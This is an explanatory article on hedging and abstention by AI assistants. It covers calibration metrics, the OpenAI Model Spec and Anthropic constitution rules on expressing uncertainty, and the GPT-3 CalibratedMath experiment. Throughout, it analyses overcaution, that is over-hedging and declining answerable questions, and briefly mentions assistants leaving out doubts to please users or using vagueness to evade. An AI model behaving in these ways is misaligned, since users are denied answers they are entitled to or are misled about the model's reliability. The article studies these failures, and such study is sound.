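# Hedging in AI Assistants: When Saying "I'm Not Sure" Is Honest and When It Is Overcautious

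## What hedging is and how it is measured

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals less than full confidence in a statement, such as "I think" or "possibly". AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude hedge much as people do, and the companies that build them can train them to do so more or less often. Some hedging is useful because assistants still get facts wrong, and a reader who sees an exact date without a hedge will assume the writer knows it. But training can go too far, so that the assistant expresses doubt about things it nearly always gets right or declines questions it would have answered correctly.

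### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks where and when Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. The answer is the journal *Scientific Memoirs*, in 1843. Suppose also that the assistant is dependable on journal titles and shaky on years. It could reply in any of these ways:

- "In *Scientific Memoirs*, in 1843."
- "In *Scientific Memoirs*, I think in 1843."
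- "In *Scientific Memoirs*, in 1843, but I'm an AI and any of this could be wrong."
- "I don't know."

The plain reply is correct, but it would have read the same if the year had been a guess. "I think in 1843" marks only the year as doubtful, so the user can rely on the journal and look up the year. The blanket disclaimer applies the same doubt to both. If an assistant attaches it to every reply, users can't tell which replies to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the general point that a model that hedges uniformly provides no signal. "I don't know" is an abstention, meaning the assistant gives no answer. By abstaining, the assistant avoids giving a wrong year but also withholds the journal.

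Over-hedging means hedging more often or more strongly than the model's reliability warrants. Over-abstention means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. For example, "I think in 1843" is a reasonable hedge from a model that gets such years right 70% of the time, but over-hedging from one that gets them right 99% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules on when their assistants should hedge, but telling whether an assistant hedges or abstains too much requires measuring its accuracy across many questions.

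Two other kinds of caution, vagueness and abstention, look like hedges but need separate treatment. An assistant unsure of the year could write "in the 1840s", which is less specific but contains no hedge, because it asserts without qualification that the year was one of ten. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The method samples a model's answers to a question repeatedly, groups the ones that agree, and then writes a vaguer claim that covers more of the groups. In this scheme, abstention is the extreme case, a reply so vague that it rules nothing out. A study that only counts hedging words would miss this kind of caution.

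A caveat about risk or liability can also look like a hedge. "Talk to a doctor before changing the dose" may be sensible advice, but it doesn't indicate whether the dose in the previous sentence is right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research showing that speakers hedge to be polite to a superior, when the consequences are serious, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Language models learn from text by such speakers, so a "might" in a model's output need not reflect doubt about the fact.

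### Where an assistant's hedges come from

AI assistants learn to hedge in stages. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, continues any text in a plausible style. Yona and colleagues note that base models rarely express doubt unprompted, because so much of the internet text they learn from has an authoritative tone.

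Everything after that first stage is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by collecting questions with good replies and adjusting the network to make similar replies more probable. If the examples contain "I'm not sure of the year", the model learns to use the phrase. In the next step, preference training, human raters compare alternative answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then generates its own answers, the reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

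Training methods vary by company. Anthropic says it trains Claude on documents that reflect its written principles, example responses to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement-learning tasks. Claude generates some of the training data, including rankings of possible responses, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

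None of these stages automatically ties a hedge to real doubt. Yona and colleagues explain that a fixed set of example answers is a particular problem because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model has learned by that point in training. An example that pairs "I don't know" with a fact the model has already learned trains it to express unwarranted doubt. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, which may look like self-knowledge to an observer.

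### Scoring ten answers

An assistant might answer ten questions about dates, stating six answers plainly and putting "I think" in front of the other four.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Hedged | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All ten | 7 | 3 | 30% |

The hedges are informative here, since hedged answers were wrong three times as often as plain ones. Two of the four hedged answers were correct, but answers hedged as "about 60% likely" should be correct six times in ten, so those two hedges are not necessarily mistakes. An assistant is over-hedging if its hedged answers are correct far more often than their wording suggests, and four answers are too few to establish that.

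Finer measures need numbers. Some studies ask for verbalized confidence, a confidence level that the model writes out as a number or in words. Suppose that "I think" stands for 60% and a plain statement for 90%. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The assistant in the table is slightly overconfident on both counts, with 83% of its plain answers right and 50% of its hedged ones. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

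$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

For the ten answers this comes to 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.08.

If the assistant instead attached "I'm about 70% sure" to all ten answers, its calibration error would be zero, a perfect score, because seven of the ten are right. But the disclaimer would not help a reader tell which answers are right. AUROC measures this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table yields 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Confidence puts 10 of them in the correct order and 2 in the wrong order, and 9 are ties, so the AUROC is (10 + 4.5) / 21, or 0.69. The blanket 70% ties every pair and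 scores 0.5. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance, for hedges that models produced without being asked.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the squared difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which researchers average over all answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The assistant that hedges selectively scores 0.19 and the one that always states 70% confidence scores 0.21, so this measure, unlike calibration error, ranks the more useful assistant first.

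### The price of not answering

If the assistant had declined the four questions on which it hedged, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, would have fallen from 100% to 60%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, would have fallen from 30% to 17%. It would have withheld two wrong dates and two correct ones, and withholding the correct ones is over-abstention.

Yona and colleagues simulated a larger version of this trade. Their simulated model was well calibrated, had a 25% error rate and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The AUROC values they found in the literature for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. We can't calculate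 the exact loss for any released assistant from simulated data, but losses of this size explain why hedging appeals to researchers as an alternative to abstaining. Hedging keeps the correct answers available to the user, but it also keeps the errors, and it only helps a reader who takes notice of the hedge.

Studies also differ in how they count abstentions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) treats "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing AUROC but leaves it out when computing calibration error. If an assistant often abstains, its two scores therefore cover different sets of questions.

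### Faithful hedging

All of these measures compare an assistant's words with the facts. Hedging can also be judged by whether it matches the model's internal confidence, and it is called faithful if it does, even when that confidence is inaccurate. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times. If a model answers 1843 in twelve of twenty runs and gives other years in the rest, its confidence in 1843 is roughly 60%, so "I think in 1843" is faithful but a plain "1843" is not. If it gives the wrong year, 1845, all twenty times, a plain "1845" is still faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will fix them.

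*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A language model picks out each assertion in an answer and rates how decisive it sounds. The paper compares that rating with the answering model's confidence and averages the result across confidence levels. A score of 1 means wording and confidence match exactly, 0 means they run in opposite directions, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. A model that sounds equally sure of everything scores about 0.5.

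The argument for faithfulness as a training target is that it is less demanding, since the model only has to put into words a signal it already contains and doesn't need a way to tell truth from error. This is also a weakness for the reader, because someone deciding whether to trust a date needs the hedge to reflect the model's confidence and that confidence to reflect how likely the date is to be correct.

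### What "likely" means

The worked example assumed that "I think" means 60%, but real readers don't agree on a figure. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, ran into this problem in 1951, after his office had described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking the colleagues who had approved that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

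People agree more about the meaning of some hedging words than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of them were within ten percentage points of the most common reading. "Probably" easily met that threshold, with 90% of analysts within ten points of 75%. "Likely" met it too, though its range of 60 to 80% still leaves room for disagreement. "Possibly", "might" and "believe" did not, which is awkward for an assistant because they are natural words to hedge with.

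Language models interpret some probability words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions. They compared the answers with human estimates from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which pooled 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but they put "possible" at about 51 on average, against 37 for people, and most also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. If a model uses "unlikely" the same way when it writes, a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model's number for that word.

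That experiment tested how a model interprets words on their own, which is separate from how often the model is right when it uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated the latter for an older model, GPT-4o. They fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which of the model's answers to a set of science questions were correct. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, while people put it at 0.85. The value for "likely" was exactly zero, which is hard to take literally and probably reflects a small number of uses, so the individual figures deserve less weight than the general mismatch.

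Any study that scores hedges as probabilities has to choose how to convert words to numbers, and the choice affects the result. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences, then discarded those too far from the average of their most careful raters. This left fewer than 13,000 ratings, and only about 1,600 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the final test set. A small program trained on human ratings came within about 7 points of the human average on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5, with a prompt from earlier research, missed by about 17. Both figures come from sentences on which people more or less agreed, so the error on everyday hedges is likely to be larger. Comparing the error rates of hedged and plain answers, as in the table of ten dates, avoids the conversion but treats "I'm fairly sure" and "this is a wild guess" as the same thing.

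## What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat being open about uncertainty as part of honesty. The reasoning predates AI assistants and comes from the philosophy of assertion, which studies what speakers commit themselves to when they state something as fact.

### Why a plain guess misleads

Someone who says "The notes came out in 1843" gives a date and implies that she is in a position to give it. Listeners rely on both. If they doubt her, they ask "How do you know?", and if she replies "I don't, I guessed", she has admitted a fault even though the date is right. In his 2000 book *Knowledge and Its Limits*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson used observations like this to argue for the rule that people should assert only what they know.

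Some of the best-known evidence for the rule comes from a lottery example. Suppose a man holds one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but he hasn't heard the result. A friend tells him, "Your ticket didn't win." She is almost certainly right, but if he learns that she had only worked out the odds, he can fairly complain that she spoke as if she had seen the result. He would have no complaint if she had said, "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win."

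An assistant's guess has the same defect when it is stated without a hedge. A user who reads "in 1843" infers that the assistant has a reliable basis for the year. If the year was only the most likely of several candidates, the user trusts the answer more than they should. Even if the year is correct, the user will extend the same trust to the next unhedged date, which may be wrong. Adding two words, as in "I think in 1843", prevents the false inference.

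This argument doesn't require a language model to know things in the way people do, and it holds even if Williamson's rule is too strict. Jennifer Lackey's 2007 paper *Norms of Assertion* argues that it is. In one of her examples, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches her pupils evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe what she asserts, so she can't know it, yet Lackey sees nothing wrong with the assertion. On Lackey's view, a speaker needs only good enough reasons for the statement, which a guesser lacks. Matthew Weiner's 2005 paper *Must We Know What We Say?* defends a more permissive rule, under which an assertion only has to be true. A lucky guess meets that rule, but a guesser can't tell beforehand whether she will be lucky.

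The same reasoning counts against over-hedging. If the assistant gets such dates right 99% of the time but still writes "I think in 1843", the reader will doubt a date she could have relied on. The hedge misrepresents the assistant's reliability by understating it, though this usually does less harm than overstating it.

### Hedging as evasion

Hedges can also let a speaker avoid commitment. An assistant that wrote "I think in 1843" has not strictly said anything false if the year turns out to be 1842. Research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues shows that people hedge for this reason, and a company worried about complaints has a motive to train its assistant to do the same.

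The objection is strongest against a single hedge. Over many answers, hedging does commit the speaker to something, because anyone can count how often the hedged answers are right and compare that with the confidence the wording expressed.

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't help with a reply that gives no answer. "Sources vary on the publication details" can't be wrong about the year because it doesn't give one, while "I think in 1843" can be checked.

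In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. The assistant breaks OpenAI's rules if it states the motive as fact, or if it answers that the motive is hard to know and everything is just speculation. In the approved reply, the assistant says what reports suggest, adds a possible reason and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

### OpenAI's rule for expressing uncertainty

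The example comes from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition has a section on hedging and abstention called "Express uncertainty" (OpenAI, 2025). The section is a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in the Spec, so context alone can override it. For example, a user who sets up a quick-fire quiz and wants best guesses has in effect overridden it.

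OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should mention its doubt if that "would (or should) influence" what the user does. The assistant should consider how uncertain it is and how much a wrong answer could harm the user. Suppose it is 70% sure that Lovelace's notes appeared in 1843. Adding "I think" probably won't change what a user does if he is only settling an idle argument, but a stonemason about to carve the year on a plaque should look it up first. Because the rule includes "or should", the assistant should warn the stonemason even if he is in a hurry and likely to ignore the hedge.

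OpenAI's rule of thumb can conflict with the honesty argument. For the idle user, it seems to allow a plain "1843" at 70% confidence, while under Williamson's rule the plain statement is improper whoever reads it. OpenAI's approach spares people hedges that make no difference to them. But someone who reads a plain statement can't tell whether the assistant was sure or had judged the matter too trivial for a hedge. The assistant also often can't tell whether it is answering the idle user or the stonemason.

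High stakes call for "more explicit expressions of uncertainty". But if an assistant says "I think" about a drug dose because an error would be dangerous, and about a film's release date because it is unsure, the phrase has two meanings. More explicit wording could distinguish them. From "I'm fairly confident of this dose, but check the label, because a mistake would be serious", the patient learns how confident the assistant is and why to check.

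OpenAI wants its assistant to express uncertainty in ordinary words unless a user or developer asks for percentages. The assistant should write "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. It can also name the source of the doubt, as in "If my calculations are correct". These phrases sound natural, and a figure such as "63% likely" would suggest a precision that the model may not have. But such words can be ambiguous. The intelligence analysts in Wark's survey reached no consensus on what several words meant, including "might" and "believe".

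Two examples show how OpenAI applies the rule. The first concerns MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a very different string, so a model that hasn't memorised the string has practically no chance of producing it without a tool. The string for "hello" appears in countless programming tutorials. OpenAI approves of an assistant that simply gives it, and considers it a minor fault to put "If I remember correctly" before the right string. OpenAI doesn't expect a model to have memorised the string for "gremlin", so the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes the answer. Giving a wrong string is a violation even if the assistant hedges, and a more serious one if it doesn't.

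The hash example is simple because the model's answer is either almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. The only difficulty is recognising which, and a rule can't do that for the model.

In the second example, a user asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct in the last ice age. OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects "127". That figure is within the accepted range and could be correct, but an exact count implies that somebody has counted, just as a plain date implies that the speaker knows it. The remedy is to give a less specific answer that the evidence supports, an approach that Jiang and colleagues built into a method. OpenAI's preference for words over percentages therefore applies to the assistant's confidence, not to the quantity itself, which can be given as a numerical range.

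In other examples, the assistant should resolve its doubt rather than express it. Asked for the population of Paraguay, it should search the web for a current estimate, and stating a figure from the 2022 census as current is a violation. When no tool can settle the matter, a specific warning helps. For example, an assistant that has written a poem with a set number of syllables per line, and is very unsure of its count, should suggest that the user double-check. In the same section, OpenAI asks the assistant to express doubt openly about whether AI can be conscious, but that is an unsettled question and has little to do with how often the assistant gets facts right.

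### From a ranking to a threshold

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI's ranking is less detailed than its examples. When an assistant tries two approaches to a hard competition math problem and reports that it failed, its response is graded as having "minor issues". A response that offers a flawed solution and names the doubtful assumption gets the same grade, although the ranking places "no answer" above a hedged wrong answer. Replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, as is giving a confident wrong solution. "No answer" can evidently mean an honest failure or a refusal to try, and OpenAI grades the refusal much more harshly.

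An assistant that is 60% sure of a date also can't use the ranking alone to decide whether to answer plainly, hedge or abstain. It has to choose without knowing whether the date is right, and a plain answer is the best outcome if it is right and the worst if it is wrong. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, and the ranking gives only their order.

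Numbers make this concrete. The values here are purely illustrative, and OpenAI assigns none: 1 for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −1 for a confident wrong answer. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected values are:

$$\text{plain} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

$$\text{hedged} = 0.8p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.3p - 0.5$$

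$$\text{no answer} = 0$$

With these values, the assistant should abstain when *p* is below about 0.38, because the expected value of hedging, 1.3*p* − 0.5, is then less than zero, the value of abstaining. It should answer plainly when *p* is above about 0.71, because the expected value of a plain answer, 2*p* − 1, is then higher than that of hedging. Between those thresholds, it should hedge. At 60%, for example, hedging has an expected value of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a plain answer.

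Other values in the same order give quite different instructions:

| Values | Abstain | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| Confident wrong answer worth −5 | below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.96 | above 0.96 |
| Confident wrong answer worth −5, hedged wrong answer worth −2 | below 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.94 | above 0.94 |
| Hedged right answer worth 0.5, the rest as above | below 0.50 | never | above 0.50 |

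The second row could describe a question about a drug dose. Multiplying the penalty for a confident error by five doesn't change the lower threshold, because that threshold depends only on how hedging compares with silence. But a plain answer is now best only above 0.96, which illustrates OpenAI's point about stakes.

That row applies if the hedge protects the patient. If many patients would take the dose anyway, a hedged error is also dangerous, so its value in the third row is −2. Abstaining is then best up to a confidence of 0.71, which would have been high enough to justify a plain answer under the original values.

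In the last row, hedged right answers are worth less, perhaps because users find them irritating or ignore them. Hedging is then not the best choice at any probability, even though the five outcomes remain in OpenAI's order. A developer could therefore train a model on rewards that follow OpenAI's ranking and still give it no reason to hedge.

The calculation also shows how demanding the honesty argument is. A threshold of 0.71 allows plain statements that have almost a 29% chance of being wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing. For plain answers to be best only above 99% confidence, with the other values unchanged, a confident wrong answer would have to be worth about −20. Even that would not satisfy Williamson, because the friend in the lottery example was far more than 99% sure, and on Williamson's account a high probability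 is not enough for knowledge.

A wide hedging band can also make hedges less informative. In the dose example, "I think" would fit both an answer with a 40% chance of being correct and one with a 95% chance. A patient who saw only those two words would learn very little about how likely the answer was to be correct, so an assistant with a wide band needs several grades of hedge.

These calculations assume the assistant knows *p*, but a real assistant has to estimate it. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the assistant puts it at 0.97. With the original values, it answers plainly and loses little, with an expected gain of 0.20 instead of 0.28. Overconfidence does the most damage when the stakes are high. If a confident error is valued at −5, the same mistake turns an expected gain of 0.28 into an expected loss of 1.4.

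### The 2026 revisions and compliance tests

OpenAI has since revised the Spec more than once. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The changes on premises and capabilities both concern honesty problems that hedging a fact is not enough to solve. If a user asks why Lovelace waited until 1853 to publish her notes, "I think she was ill" hedges the reason but leaves the wrong year uncorrected. Similarly, an assistant that can't open a web page but implies that it has checked one gives the user a false reason to trust it, even if it carefully hedges the date.

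A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This applies to hedging too, since an assistant trying to please a user who plainly wants certainty might leave out its doubts.

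In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same criticism applies to the older hash example, which covers a string that the model has certainly seen and one that it almost certainly can't produce, because most of the difficult cases for hedging fall between those two.

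The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't always comply. OpenAI says the document in many ways describes how its models already behave but is also a target, and it doesn't claim that they meet it perfectly yet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec, and lists honesty and factuality among the behaviours the Spec covers.

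It is hard to judge from one reply whether an assistant has followed a rule about hedging. For example, whether "I think in 1843" is over-hedged depends on how often the model gets such years right. A grader can mark the hash example because OpenAI has decided in advance what a model should remember. For most questions, the grader also needs to know how often the model answers many similar questions correctly.

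### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 as a constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The constitution therefore doesn't rank outcomes or list approved phrases for expressing doubt.

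Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, whereas OpenAI's rule of thumb starts from what the user will do next. An assistant that is 70% sure of its answer to the idle user's question about Lovelace's notes therefore has a reason to write "I think", even if the hedge won't affect what the user does. This is closer to the honesty argument, but it risks more hedges than anyone needs. Anthropic guards against that by listing needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant.

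Anthropic's constitution rules out white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through technically true statements. A correct guess stated without a hedge also gives a false impression, that the model knew the answer, but the model may not have intended to mislead anyone. The constitution's demand for calibration covers this case regardless of intent.

To address the evasion objection, Anthropic says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may choose what to emphasise and may put things kindly. Claude may also openly decline to answer, because the user can then tell that they haven't been given an answer. If someone asks whether their business plan will work and Claude thinks it will probably fail, "There are many factors to consider" would be evasive. "I think it will probably fail, mainly because the rent is too high, though I'm unsure about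 local demand" contains three hedges but still gives a view. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

This condemnation of vagueness is compatible with OpenAI's approval of "over 100" extinct species. The imprecise figure is honest if the assistant can't support a more precise one, but evasive if the assistant is confident of an exact count and rounds it off to avoid being caught in an error. Someone who sees only the reply can't tell which is true, and would have to press the assistant for an exact number to find out.

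### What the companies leave to judgment

Neither company says how sure an assistant must be to answer without hedging. OpenAI leaves the assistant to estimate how much an error would harm a user it knows little about, and to decide whether a hedge should change the user's plans. It also groups hedging phrases by whether the assistant has a leading guess, but doesn't say whether "I think" suits 55% confidence, 80% or both. Anthropic doesn't specify how an assistant should put calibrated confidence into words, or when a caveat becomes needless.

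Both companies have chosen this openness. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that the October rewrite aims for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A fixed threshold would be easier to test, but the dose example shows that one number would not suit both medicine and trivia. This kind of judgment requires a model that can tell its reliable answers from its guesses, an ability that neither document can provide.

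## GPT-3 learns to state its confidence in words

An early experiment suggested that a language model can learn, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and say so. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a base model OpenAI introduced in 2020, to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. They believed they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers in natural language. GPT-3 produced both the answer and the confidence, whereas an earlier chatbot that expressed doubt relied on a separate network to select its phrases, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

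### Arithmetic as a test of confidence

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. A program generates the questions, and most tasks have easier and harder versions that differ in the number of digits and how the numbers are written. The training questions covered addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. One group of test questions covered multiplication, division, percentages and fractions, and the other had questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100".

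Arithmetic suited the purpose because GPT-3's mistakes were unlike people's. GPT-3 did much worse than most people on products as simple as 2 × 3 × 7, so it would have been badly calibrated if it had copied the confidence people express about such problems.

The tests also measured whether GPT-3 could adjust its confidence when questions were easier. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the multi-answer tasks, so a model that had only learned to sound doubtful would hedge too much on the multi-answer questions.

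### Turning accuracy into labels

Lin and colleagues needed training examples that paired an answer with a suitable level of confidence. They took 100 questions from each version of each training task, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the share that were right. They used that share as the confidence label for all 100 answers.

Suppose GPT-3 got 61 out of 100 subtractions of one type right. All 100 answers, including the 39 wrong ones, would get the label "Confidence: 61%". A model that reproduced this label would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but like a blanket disclaimer, the label wouldn't help anyone find the errors. The model's Brier score would be 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.24. A model that stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score 0, the best possible, but training on these labels would move its stated confidence towards 61%.

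Lin and colleagues knew about this problem. They stopped training after roughly 2,700 of their 10,000 or so examples, because the Brier score on individual training answers had stopped improving even though the model was still getting closer to the labels. They considered reinforcement learning, a more principled method that can score each stated confidence against the outcome, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's service.

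The researchers trained GPT-3 only to state its confidence and scored that confidence on the model's original answers, so any improvement came from more accurate confidence, not better arithmetic.

One version of GPT-3 gave percentages and another chose among five words. Each word stood for a band 20 percentage points wide and was scored as the midpoint of that band, such as 70% for the second-highest. The reported results for words come from a version that used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which worked very slightly better than the more natural scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 could learn what "john" meant only from the training examples. The results therefore show that it could learn a five-step code, but they are little evidence of whether it would use an ordinary phrase such as "I think" the way a reader understands it.

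### Results on unfamiliar questions

GPT-3 was much better calibrated on the training tasks than on the new ones, though Lin and colleagues show this only in a graph. On the new tasks, they compared its stated confidence with two measures based on its output probabilities. The first was the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer, without extra training. For the second, they trained GPT-3 to label its answers true or false and used the probability it assigned to "True". They also compared its stated confidence with a constant guess, the single confidence level that scored best on the training questions.

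In this table lower is better throughout, and calibration error is an average over equal-sized groups of answers.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
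| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated percentages did best on the multi-answer questions. Part of their lead over the answer's own probability comes from the type of question. If someone asks for any number below 100, a model can be certain that 37 is correct and still have a low probability of writing it, because many other answers are also correct.

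The winning score is also modest. Saying 50% every time earns a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any set of questions, and only the stated percentages beat that. The model had raised its confidence on the easier questions, but not by enough. In one example from Lin and colleagues' slides, it gives 518 as a number smaller than 621 with 45% confidence, which is clearly over-hedging.

On multiplication and division, both measures based on output probabilities beat both forms of stated confidence. Stated percentages had a slightly worse Brier score than the constant guess and more than twice its calibration error. The constant guess was hard to beat because GPT-3 was only somewhat less accurate on these questions than on the training set. Calculating from the published scores gives about 26% for the constant guess and about 18% for GPT-3's accuracy on these questions.

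Lin and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training on multiplication and division and testing on the other two groups. GPT-3's stated percentages then had a calibration error of 0.099 on addition and subtraction but 0.407 on the multi-answer questions, which was slightly worse than a constant guess. The training set contained hardly any labels above 50%, and the model appeared to produce only percentages it had seen in training. An assistant that learned to hedge mainly from hard questions could likewise struggle to sound sure about easy ones.

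### What GPT-3 had learned

Lin and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already had. To support this they had to rule out simpler explanations.

The easiest explanation to dismiss is that GPT-3 copied human confidence, because its errors are so unlike people's. The model also wasn't simply reporting the probability of its answer, since stated confidence and answer probability performed differently on the multi-answer questions, and their errors on multiplication and division were only moderately correlated. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) similarly found internal signals in another model that explained much of its stated confidence beyond what output probabilities could.

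GPT-3 might instead have learned a rule of thumb, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was clearly worse than that of GPT-3's word version on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127), but only slightly worse on the multi-answer questions (0.297 against 0.290). It was also a weak baseline, because it had seen only the training tasks and so could not learn that multiplication is harder than addition, which GPT-3 could have picked up from its original training text.

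Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence of existing uncertainty in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. A simple classifier could partly separate right from wrong answers using GPT-3's embeddings of each question and answer. However, the embeddings came from a different version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had adapted for comparing the meaning of texts. The classifier also did worse than a constant confidence of 50% on the multi-answer questions.

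Lin and colleagues also put 50 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt without changing the network, and its calibration came close to that of the fine-tuned model. They argued that 50 examples are too few to teach a model new signs of difficulty that work across so many tasks, so GPT-3 probably had them already.

Both results fit equally well whether the model's stated confidence tracks how hard the question is or how likely its particular answer is to be wrong. The labels can't separate these explanations because they gave the same confidence to every answer to a given type of question. Lin and colleagues were more cautious in their slides than in the paper's abstract. They answered "Not for heuristics we tested" to whether the model relied on simple rules, and "Maybe" to whether it used features it already had.

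Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) later tested the difference more directly in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained models to predict whether each answer was right, then repeated the training with the model's answers replaced by wrong ones but the original right-or-wrong labels kept, so that only the question could help. The predictions were still surprisingly good but significantly worse than before, which suggests that much of the skill comes from judging the question and some from judging the answer.

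A model doesn't need special access to its own workings even to judge whether its answer is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models to predict which exam questions one of them, Llama3-70B, would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and those of the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B were 78.2% accurate.

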